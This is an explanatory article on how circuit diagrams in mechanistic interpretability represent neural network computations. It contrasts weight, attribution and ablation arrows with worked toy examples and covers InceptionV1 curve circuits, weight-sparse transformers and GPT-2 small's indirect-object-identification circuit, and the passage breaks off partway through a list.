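# Circuit diagrams for reporting how neural networks compute

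## What a circuit diagram of a neural network shows

A circuit diagram of a neural network uses labelled nodes and arrows to show a small part of a trained network. The person who draws it claims that this part produces a particular behaviour, such as detecting curves in an image or completing a sentence with the right name. These diagrams come from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain networks' behaviour by their internal computations. Two circuit diagrams can look almost identical even though their nodes and arrows stand for quite different things.

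### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation, and its smallest unit is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum (its preactivation) through a simple nonlinear function. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The neuron's output, called its activation, changes from input to input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier ones.

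Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token position. This list is the residual stream: every component reads from it and adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the stream after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

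h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 encodes the input tokens, and the other terms are what the attention heads and MLP layers have added so far. The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can examine what a single term contributed. This is a large part of why it makes sense to draw components as separate boxes.

An attention head copies information from some token positions to others. It compares a "query" computed at one position with a "key" computed at each position it can look at, turns the comparisons into proportions, and uses them to weight the information it mixes from those positions. GPT-2 small, a language model that interpretability researchers often study, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. An MLP layer handles each position separately. It expands the numbers at that position into a larger layer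 of neurons, applies the nonlinear function, and adds the result back to the residual stream. A final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more probable as the next one. Many experiments track the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer.

### From the whole computation to a circuit

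*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a computational graph as one whose nodes are components of the network "at some level of granularity" and whose directed edges show how information flows between them. The researcher chooses the granularity, so a node can be a whole attention layer, a single head, or a single head at one token position. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that carries out some behaviour of interest. A circuit diagram therefore also implies that the rest of the network matters little for that behaviour.

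A circuit diagram describes what a neural network learned to compute. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." An architecture diagram shows how engineers built the network. People sometimes confuse the two, as both consist of boxes and arrows, often with the same labels. Millière and Buckner include an architecture diagram of a transformer, in which tokens enter, a stack of attention and MLP blocks reads from the residual stream and writes to it, and a final step turns the result back into tokens. That diagram would be just as correct if the network had random weights and had never been trained on any text, but a circuit diagram of the trained network would not be.

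The full list of weights doesn't close this gap by itself. Millière and Buckner point out that one could in principle write out a language model as a single, complete mathematical function and still have no explanation of why it gave a specific answer in a specific context. Unlike an architecture diagram, which an engineer can check against the code, a circuit diagram is an empirical hypothesis. Researchers have to identify the relevant part of the network and show that the labels correctly describe what it does.

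### Definitions of a circuit

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) defines a circuit as a computational subgraph made up of a set of features and the weighted edges between them in the original network. A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations, either a single neuron or a weighted combination of several. An edge connects two features if they lie in adjacent layers. If the features are single neurons, the edge's weight is the network weight connecting them. If they are combinations n1 and n2, it is n1·W·n2ᵀ, where W is the matrix of weights between the layers.

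Olah and colleagues allow combinations of neurons as nodes because a single neuron often responds to several different things, which makes it a bad node. In InceptionV1, the image classifier they studied, one neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They note that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single edge between them represents 25 connections that can't be considered separately.

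In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their nodes are terms in the model's calculation, such as attention heads, whether or not anyone can say what those terms represent. The edges are interactions between the terms. They call this definition more coarse-grained than the 2020 one.

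The larger change is that one can run their circuit. They define C(x), the output of circuit C on input x, as the logits the model produces when every node outside C is knocked out. In practice, they knocked out the other attention heads and left the MLP layers running. Anyone can then score the circuit on the task and compare that score with the full model's.

A definition like this depends on what "knocking out" a node means. Researchers call this ablation, and the simplest version sets the node's activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing activations gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may rely on a node's usual output as a constant. So they used mean ablation, which replaces the node's activation with its average over a set of reference inputs. This removes information that varies across those inputs and keeps what they share.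 Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. An averaged head's output could still indicate that a name was present, but not which name it was or that one of the names occurred twice. If they had averaged over the original sentences, where one name always occurs twice, information about the repetition would have survived the ablation and kept helping the model. The same heads could score differently with other reference inputs, so the choice of inputs is part of the circuit's definition.

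The term "circuit" is now used broadly enough to cover both papers. In the 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the directed, acyclic graph of a fixed model computation. Its nodes may be components (an attention or MLP layer) or representational units (features), and its edges represent "information flow or transformation between nodes". They also distinguish circuits for a capability, which a researcher tests on a dataset of examples, from circuits for a single query. A circuit doesn't have to run from the input to the output. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* includes both end-to-end circuits, like the one for "Mary", and circuits that detect curves in images, which end at a neuron inside the network. It also describes the term as "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined".

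Of these definitions, the survey's is probably the most useful general one, but it doesn't specify what quantity an edge carries, which is the bigger gap for someone reading a diagram.

### What an arrow can mean

In the diagrams of Olah and colleagues, an arrow represents a weight, which is a number learned in training. Activity in the earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. The weight doesn't change with the input, so the arrow applies in every context.

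The drawback of that generality is that a large weight may connect two things that never interact in practice. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a one-layer transformer. On the direct path from the current token to the logits, the largest weight out of the token "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This is a "virtual" weight, the product of the matrices along the path. The network passes more connections through the residual stream than the stream has room for, and some of them are noise. Other paths normally outweigh this one. A diagram of only the largest weights would still include it, even though its measured effect on the model's output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from the same token.

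A researcher measures **the effect of an intervention** by changing something inside the running network and recording the result. One such change is ablation. Another is activation patching, which replaces a node's activation with the one the same node has on a different input. In an example from Millière and Buckner, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" and swaps in one stored activation partway through. If "Paris" becomes much more probable, the component whose activation was swapped carried information that the answer depends on.

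Wang and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting from the sentence the model gets right, inserting activations from a sentence with random names, and recording how far the logit difference fell. They also used a technique they call path patching, which changes a node's signal only along chosen paths to a receiving component, while the rest of the network gets the original signal. Path patching can therefore provide a number for an arrow in the diagram, rather than for a whole node as ordinary ablation does.

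**An attribution on one input.** Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, draw graphs of the features active on a single prompt, using a more readable substitute for parts of the model. Their arrow from a source s to a target t has the value

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is the weight between the two in the substitute network. They hold most of the nonlinear steps fixed at the values those steps have on the prompt, so the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its preactivation. The arrow tells the reader how that sum came about. It is not a measurement of what would happen without the source, and Ameisen and colleagues ran separate perturbation experiments to find that out. The results were generally in qualitative agreement with the graphs, with some deviations.

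Other attributions are designed to estimate the effect of an intervention with less computation. Edge attribution patching, which Barez and colleagues describe in their survey, takes the difference between an edge's signal on a clean input and on a corrupted one, and multiplies it by the gradient (how fast the output changes as that signal changes). This scores every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas testing the edges one at a time takes a forward pass for each. The estimate treats the network as linear, so it can be wrong where the network isn't.

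### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs a and b, two neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(a)

h2 = ReLU(b − a)

y = 2·h1 + 3·h2

With a = 1 and b = 0, the neurons have activations 1 and 0, and y is 2. With a = 1 and b = 3, they have activations 1 and 2, and y is 8. The table gives the value of every arrow in all three senses. "Ablation" is how much the target falls when zero replaces what the source sends along that arrow alone, so a negative number means the target rises. Attributions into h1 and h2 refer to the sum before ReLU.

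| Arrow | Weight | Attribution (a=1, b=0) | Ablation (a=1, b=0) | Attribution (a=1, b=3) | Ablation (a=1, b=3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → h1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a → h2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| b → h2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| h1 → y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| h2 → y | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The arrow from h2 to y always has weight 3, but its attribution is 0 on the first input and 6 on the second. A diagram of weights would show it as the strongest arrow into y, while an attribution diagram for the first input would omit it.

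The arrow from b to h2 has three different values on the second input. Its weight is 1. Its attribution is 3, because b adds 3 to the sum that h2 receives. Since a subtracts 1, that sum is 2. Ablating the arrow drops the sum to −1, but ReLU outputs 0 for negative sums, so h2 falls by only 2.

The measured effect of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. Mean ablation sets h2 to 1, its average over the two inputs. This lowers y from 8 to 5 on the second input and raises it from 2 to 5 on the first, whereas zero ablation leaves y unchanged on the first input.

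The result also depends on whether the experiment changes a node or a path. On the second input, setting a to zero everywhere raises y from 8 to 9, so a appears to lower the output slightly. This small effect combines two larger, opposite ones. Changing only what a sends to h1 lowers y to 6, and changing only what it sends to h2 raises y to 11.

So far the attributions into y have matched the zero ablations, because y is a weighted sum of its inputs. Now let y = max(h1, h2), with h1 = 1.0 and h2 = 0.9. A tiny change in h1 changes y by the same amount, so the gradient for h1 is 1, and activation times gradient attributes the whole output, 1.0, to h1. The attribution of h2 is 0. But ablating h1 lowers y by only 0.1, because y then equals h2, and ablating h2 alone doesn't change y. The output falls to 0 only when both are ablated.

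Patching in the same direction as in the capital-cities example gives another result. In a run where both neurons are at zero, restoring h1 alone brings y back to 1.0, and restoring h2 alone brings it to 0.9. Both neurons look important here, though they looked nearly irrelevant in the ablation experiment.

Trained networks can also compensate for missing parts. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the job. They suspect the cause is dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and so encourages it to develop backups. A node can therefore contribute to the normal run, and have a large attribution, even if ablating it barely changes the behaviour. Readers need to know whether a diagram's arrows show attributions or ablation effects before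 they draw conclusions from a thick or missing arrow.

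## Drawing a circuit from the weights

Weights are the easiest arrows to obtain, because anyone with a copy of the trained network can look up their exact values. Working out what they mean is hard. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, where the weights are the machine instructions and there is no record of what any variable stands for. The paper's method comes from work on InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied.

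### From an array of numbers to a picture

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. It applies each neuron at every position in the image, always with the same weights, and each time the neuron receives input from a small patch of the previous layer. The outputs of one neuron across all positions make up a channel. The weights between two layers therefore form an array with four dimensions: horizontal position in the patch, vertical position, input channel and output channel. Fixing the two channels leaves a flat grid of numbers, which is small enough to draw. The procedure is:

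1. Choose the neuron to explain. This fixes the output channel.
2. Find the input channels with the largest weights to that neuron, positive or negative.
3. Draw the weights from each of these channels as a grid, with different colours for positive and negative values.
4. Put a picture at each end of the connection to show what the two neurons respond to.

The picture is usually a feature visualization, an image that a computer adjusts step by step to excite the neuron as strongly as possible. Voss and colleagues call these images automatic variable names. Olah and colleagues also consider them causal evidence, since everything in the image is there because it made the neuron fire more.

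Photographs alone can suggest the wrong name for a neuron. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines a neuron whose strongest responses are often to photographs of clocks, although its feature visualization is a plain curve. But a feature visualization shows only the most extreme response, and this neuron fires in 11% of cases, mostly weakly. Cammarata therefore sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. By a conservative estimate, full and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's expected activation. Some of the rest came from faint curves that he missed. The label "curve detector" seems well supported, but checking it took much more work than generating one picture.

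Here is an invented grid of the kind that step 3 produces:

| Row | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each number multiplies the earlier neuron's activation at that position. Suppose the earlier neuron has activation 1 wherever it detects a short piece of an arch. If it detects pieces at the five positions with positive weights, it adds 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 8 to the later neuron's sum. If the same arch lies one row lower, it adds −1, and with no other input the later neuron does not activate. The positions of the positive weights show where an arch raises the later neuron's sum.

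A neuron has many inputs, so Voss and colleagues often draw several grids side by side, an arrangement called small multiples. For two related families of neurons, they make a table of grids, with one family along the rows and the other along the columns, so readers can easily see how the weights change from one member of a family to the next.

Researchers also factor the weights, which means approximating many input channels as mixtures of a few components, for example by non-negative matrix factorisation. The quickest version reduces the inputs to three components and draws them in red, green and blue on a single grid. The grid shows whether a neuron's weights have a spatial pattern, but not what the neuron does.

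Factoring is more informative when the components have names. InceptionV1 contains high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side of their patch and smooth areas on the other. Voss and colleagues found that two components, one for high frequencies and one for low, largely explain the weights into six of these neurons. They then broke each component into the neurons that contribute most to it, with feature visualizations as labels.

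Components have drawbacks, though. Like a neuron, a component can mix several unrelated things. ReLU acts on individual neurons, not on mixtures of them, so a drawing of components no longer matches the steps of the network's calculation. And if every neuron gets its own set of components, the separate drawings are hard to join into a larger one.

Another option is to make one feature visualization for each position in the patch, using all the input weights at that position together. For a neuron that detects cars, this shows windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. This gives a compact overview, but the method fails if a single position responds to several very different things.

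### Reading the curve and dog-head circuits

The main curve detectors in Olah and colleagues' study are in layer mixed3b and respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Their largest inputs come from simpler curve detectors and line detectors in earlier layers.

Drawing the circuit starts with the five-by-five grid of weights between an early and a late curve detector with the same orientation. The positive weights form the shape of the curve, and the weights around them are small and negative or near zero. At each point along the large curve, the early detector responds to a short curve running in the same direction (a tangent curve), and each response excites the late detector.

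An early detector with the opposite orientation has negative weights at every point along the curve, so a curve that bends the other way inhibits the late neuron. Consistent with this, *Curve Detectors* reports that the photographs with the strongest negative effect on the neuron contain curves more than 45 degrees away from its preferred orientation. The early detectors respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, but the late ones don't respond to them, probably because of the negative weights.

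If the early and late detectors have close but not identical orientations, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the early detector fits better. Across the family, the pattern of weights rotates with the late detector's orientation. Olah and colleagues call a circuit with this symmetry equivariant. Someone drawing it can show one grid and state the rotation, provided they have checked the other grids.

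InceptionV1 has to tell apart about a hundred breeds of dog, and many of its neurons respond to parts of dogs. Its dog-head circuit spans four layers. Over three layers, one pathway detects heads that face left and a mirrored pathway detects heads that face right. At each step the pathways inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast between them. Both pathways excite neurons at the end of the circuit, which respond to a dog's head facing either way.

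The grids show detail that the arrows don't. Some neurons in the pathways respond to a head with a neck, and their weights for a head are positive only on the correct side of the neck. In the final step, the region of positive weights extends from the centre in a different direction for each pathway, so the snouts can meet at the same point.

This arrangement surprised Olah and colleagues because the network could have recognised many dogs much more simply, by looking for eyes, fur and a snout in any order. The negative weights between the pathways are the evidence against that simpler account, so a diagram with only the excitatory connections would leave out the most interesting part. The account of this circuit is less certain than that of the curve circuit. Olah and colleagues mention more direct routes from parts of the head to the final neurons, and in 2020 they still planned to test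 their account by editing the weights.

### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

If a diagram explains how a neuron works, someone should be able to build the neuron from it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Curve Circuits*. They set the weights of an artificial network by hand, following the core ideas of the algorithm they had read from InceptionV1's weights. When they showed both networks drawn curves, the artificial curve neurons responded approximately as InceptionV1's did across a range of radii and orientations.

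This is strong evidence that the algorithm in the diagram can detect curves. A vague or circular explanation would have given Olah and colleagues no weights to write down. It is weaker evidence that the natural neurons use only this algorithm, because those neurons also have many small weights whose role the researchers didn't understand. Drawn curves are also cleaner than photographs, and an approximate match can miss fine details. According to *Curve Detectors*, barely visible changes in a curve can shift the natural neurons' activations by several standard deviations.

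### Expanded weights and the boundary detectors

So far each arrow has connected neighbouring layers. Sometimes the interesting relationship is between neurons further apart, with no single weight connecting them. For these cases Voss and colleagues multiply the weight matrices along the way:

W_expanded = W₂ × W₁

Each entry of W_expanded is a sum over the routes from an early neuron to a late one. Each route contributes the weight into the intermediate neuron multiplied by the weight out of it. The calculation ignores the nonlinear function in between or replaces it with a linear one. In practice, expanded weights are computed as gradients through a linear version of the model, which avoids having to find out how the software stores each matrix. The "virtual" weight between two tokens in the previous section is the same kind of product.

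Expanded weights can simplify a circuit. One neuron in mixed3b responds to a patch with no colour in its centre, and its strongest inputs are a group of neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. The expanded weights from one layer further back show that the combined effect of those connections is to detect the absence of colour in the centre.

Expanded weights are also useful for skipping bottlenecks, which are layers with far fewer channels than the layers around them. A bottleneck compresses so much information that its neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The five-by-five grids for the curve detectors already skip a bottleneck, so they are expanded weights and ignore one ReLU.

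The method fails when that nonlinear step matters, and Voss and colleagues document a clear case. Boundary detectors in mixed3b respond to a change between fine and smooth texture in either direction. They receive input from high-low frequency detectors for both directions. A fine-texture neuron two layers back can strongly influence these intermediate detectors, but its expanded weight to the boundary detector is close to zero because excitation along one route cancels inhibition along the other.

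The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from InceptionV1. L and R are the amounts of fine texture on the left and right of the patch, p and q are two high-low frequency detectors, and D is the boundary detector:

p = ReLU(L − R)

q = ReLU(R − L)

D = 2p + 2q

The expanded weight from L to D is 2 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 0. The expanded weight from R to D is 2 × (−1) + 2 × 1 = 0. A diagram of these weights would show no connection between texture and the boundary detector.

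| L | R | p | q | Actual D | D from expanded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding texture on the right raises D from 0 to 6 if there is no texture on the left, but lowers D from 6 to 0 if there is. The expanded weight adds two routes together even though ReLU prevents both from carrying a signal at once.

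One remedy that Voss and colleagues suggest is to calculate the gradient for a particular image. With L = 3 and R = 0, the gradient is 2 for L and −2 for R. They also suggest finding the largest gradient that any input could produce, or sorting the gradients from many images into typical cases. A gradient for one image describes the network only on that image, so the caption would have to name it. When there is space, it is safer to draw the intermediate neurons.

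### Small weights and neurons with several meanings

Step 2 of the procedure keeps the largest weights and discards the rest. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much this leaves out. A typical neuron has a long tail of small weights, too many to inspect in practice, and together they could have a large effect. The hand-built curve detectors suggest that the large weights can account for most of a curve detector's behavior, but this may not hold for other neurons.

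Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, pose a different problem because even their large weights can mislead. If two neurons have five meanings each, the grid between them combines 25 connections, one for each pair of meanings, and the drawing doesn't show them separately.

Olah and colleagues describe how such neurons can arise. One neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars quite cleanly. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They call this superposition and think it saves neurons, since later layers can still tell which is present as long as cars and dogs don't appear together. A weight diagram would show a strong arrow from "car" to "dog head". The connection is real, but a reader who trusted the labels would wrongly conclude that the network uses cars to recognise dogs.

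Polysemantic neurons may be less of an obstacle in language models than researchers had assumed. Many researchers replace neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as those features. Circuits made of neurons can therefore be compact, though each neuron may still have several meanings.

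### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Voss and colleagues hoped that networks with few connections would make the long tail less of a problem. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models of this kind at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping gradually fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

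Leo Gao's post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* says that weight sparsity is also a straightforward way to rule out the noisy connections described in the previous section, though the resulting models are very expensive to train.

The nodes in these circuits are as small as possible. Each is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single residual stream channel that a component reads from or writes to. Each edge is one nonzero weight. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another therefore counts as three nodes and two edges, including the two channels.

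Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same quotation mark that opened it. In others, it has to choose whether to close a list with one bracket or two, or choose a token based on whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that could keep the prediction error below a target. It mean-ablated every other node, fixing its activation at its average over the training data. When a sparse model and a dense model (one with ordinary, mostly nonzero weights) had the same overall prediction error, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

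Gao and colleagues then worked out three circuits by hand, which took about a day each:

| Task | Parts described | Edges between these parts and the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons and 2 attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Closing a list | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 from parts left out of the description |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 |

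The full diagram for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for either type of opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as the value to copy. At the end of the string, the head finds the opening mark, copies its type and raises the score of the matching closing mark. Every step corresponds to specific weights, so this is close to a complete circuit diagram.

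The list circuit is harder to draw but had a more demanding test. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head turns the average into a yes-or-no decision about whether the list is nested. Because the average shrinks as the input gets longer (two open brackets give 0.1 among 20 tokens but 0.01 among 200), Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and the full, unpruned model did. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by adding unmatched brackets in a comment beforehand. The long-list failure also appeared in dense models of similar ability. These predictions are better evidence than the neatness of the drawing, because they concern inputs that nobody used to find the circuit.

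All the circuits also passed two ablation tests. The model still did the task when only the circuit was intact, and it did much worse when only the circuit was missing. But Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied by hand because those looked simple, and even those needed some manual cleaning. In the list circuit, they removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate, a step they warn can hide superposition. In early experiments, they found a stricter test much harder to satisfy. That test replaces the activations of unused nodes with other activations from the training data instead of the average.

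*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits don't reflect the model's "true computations". This can happen because the pruning method rewards any small set of nodes that solves the task, whether or not the full model solves it the same way. A drawing of such a circuit would show every weight correctly but not how the full model solves the task.

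In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single weights in MLP layers mean the same thing outside the chosen task. They deleted one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They counted a rule as good if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule covered no more than half the text.

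About 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model reliably passed on new text, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. One weight mattered at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that seemed to detect numbers had nine nonzero input weights, several of which were specific to numbers of a certain length, such as two or three digits.

Most of the nonzero weights still failed. Some may have a role that a simple rule about nearby tokens can't express, so 15% could be an underestimate. The rules also identify only when a weight matters, not what it computes, so they are enough to label an edge but not to explain a whole circuit.

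Researchers can also limit neuron activity instead of connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at a time. For a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something to do, 11 neurons were enough to keep 95% of the probability that the model gave to "eat". When only those neurons were switched off, 20% of that probability remained. For other prompts, the median number of neurons needed was 12. The diagram looks much like one from a weight-sparse model, but its arrows represent causal influence and each circuit is specific to one prompt.

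The main disadvantage of weight sparsity is the amount of computation it requires. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built for dense blocks of numbers. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. Increasing the total while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the model better. However, Barez and colleagues note that it remains difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

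Gao and colleagues don't expect to train leading models this way. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent that change across a bridge. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. In both experiments they changed only one node, so it isn't yet clear whether a whole circuit diagram of the sparse model would be correct for the dense one.

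## Drawing a circuit of attention heads

In an ordinary language model, almost every weight is nonzero, and each component can affect many later ones through the residual stream. A drawing of all these connections would be unreadable, so researchers who want to explain one behaviour often first run experiments to find the components involved, then draw only those. Wang and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small for the sentences about Mary and John.

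### The task

They call the task indirect object identification. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject of the second clause and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and varied which name came first. They labelled the positions that matter, so that one diagram could describe all the sentences:

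| Label | Position | Word in the example |
|---|---|---|
| IO | The indirect object | Mary |
| S1 | First mention of the subject | John |
| S1+1 | The word after S1 | went |
| S2 | Second mention of the subject | John |
| END | Last word of the prompt | to |

Over 100,000 sentences, the mean logit difference between the right and wrong names was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". However, the right name's average probability was only 49%. The logit difference ignores the probability of all other words, so a circuit found with this metric can explain how the model chooses between the two names, but not why it predicts a name at all.

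### Tracing the heads back from the output

Wang and colleagues found the heads by path patching. Here the sender is always one attention head. The receiver is the query, key or value input of a group of later heads, or the final state of the residual stream, which determines the logits. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated random names. Store the output of every head in both runs.
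2. Run the original sentence again. Give the sender its output from the random-name sentence, and hold every other head at its original output. Record what the receiver now gets.
3. Run the original sentence once more and change only the receiver's input, to the recorded value. Everything after the receiver runs normally.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched model, and average over many pairs of sentences (Wang and colleagues used more than 200).

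Step 2 stops the sender's signal from travelling through a third head. The MLP layers still run normally, so the signal can pass through them. An arrow between two heads in the finished diagram may therefore include some processing by MLP layers that the diagram doesn't show.

Wang and colleagues began at the logits, found the heads that affect them directly, and made those heads the next receivers. In their notation, 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

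| Receiver | Heads found | Where they attend | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From END to IO | Name Mover |
| Logits | 10.7, 11.10 | From END to IO | Negative Name Mover |
| Queries of the Name Movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From END to S2 | S-Inhibition |
| Values of the S-Inhibition Heads | 0.1, 3.0 | From S2 to S1 | Duplicate Token |
| Values of the S-Inhibition Heads | 5.5, 6.9 | From S2 to S1+1 | Induction |
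| Keys of the Induction Heads | 2.2, 4.11 | From S1+1 to S1 | Previous Token |
| Logits, with the Name Movers knocked out | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Varies | Backup Name Mover |

Patching a Name Mover lowers the logit difference, while patching a Negative Name Mover raises it, because Negative Name Movers normally make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads reduce the model's loss when it is wrong by making its predictions less confident.

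At each step the researcher must decide which input of a head to investigate. For the Name Movers, Wang and colleagues chose the queries. The values seemed only to copy the names, and the key at "Mary" probably holds little about the task, since the model computes it from text that comes before the second "John". The model computes the query at the last word, using the whole prompt. For the S-Inhibition Heads they tested all three inputs, and the values mattered most.

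Path patching finds heads but doesn't identify their roles, so the names in the last column come from further experiments. To test whether a head copies names, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, passed it through the head's value and output weights as if the head attended only to that name, and converted the result into logits. For each of the three Name Movers, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the Negative Name Movers, they reversed the sign of the weights and found the name in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. The S-Inhibition Heads got their name because patching all four made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John".

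There is less evidence for the earlier classes. On random text with repeated tokens, the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads attended to the expected positions. Wang and colleagues also wanted to check the weights but ran out of time. Induction Heads normally find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next, but in this circuit, later heads use their output to locate the first "John".

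#### The three missing heads

The table lists 23 heads, although Wang and colleagues state that their circuit has 26. The other three, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, were found in an appendix experiment on the keys of the S-Inhibition Heads. Head 0.10 attends from S2 to S1 like a Duplicate Token Head, but it also attends noticeably to the words between them. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 attend to S1+1 like Induction Heads, but 5.8 does so with a probability below 0.1, and 5.9 also attends to tokens before the subject. Wang and colleagues call all three "fuzzy" for this reason. A later table lists them as Duplicate Token and Induction Heads without that label, which brings those classes to three and four members.

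Someone drawing a similar circuit could put the doubtful members of a class in brackets and explain the brackets in the caption, so that a reader who counts the nodes knows which ones are doubtful.

The size of the circuit also depends on what counts as a node. Wang and colleagues describe it as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position, but it includes 18% of the model's 144 heads. The first number is much smaller because each head in the circuit counts at only one position, while the total includes every head at every position.

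### Highlighting the circuit and redrawing it

Wang and colleagues present the result in two drawings. The first shows the full graph, with the circuit in orange. The graph's nodes are whole attention layers, and the orange path leads from "Mary" to the next-token prediction. A reader can see at a glance that the circuit is part of a larger network and where it lies, but not what any of the 26 heads does.

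The second drawing is made from scratch, with the tokens down the left side and a residual stream for each. Each box holds the heads of one class. A key/value arrow shows which stream the heads in a box read from, and query and output arrows show which stream they write to. The query and output arrows go together because a head adds its result to the same stream it forms its query from.

For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the arrows read as follows:

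1. **Previous Token Heads, at "went".** The key/value arrow comes from the first "John". The output arrow leads into the stream at "went", which now contains the information that the previous word was "John".
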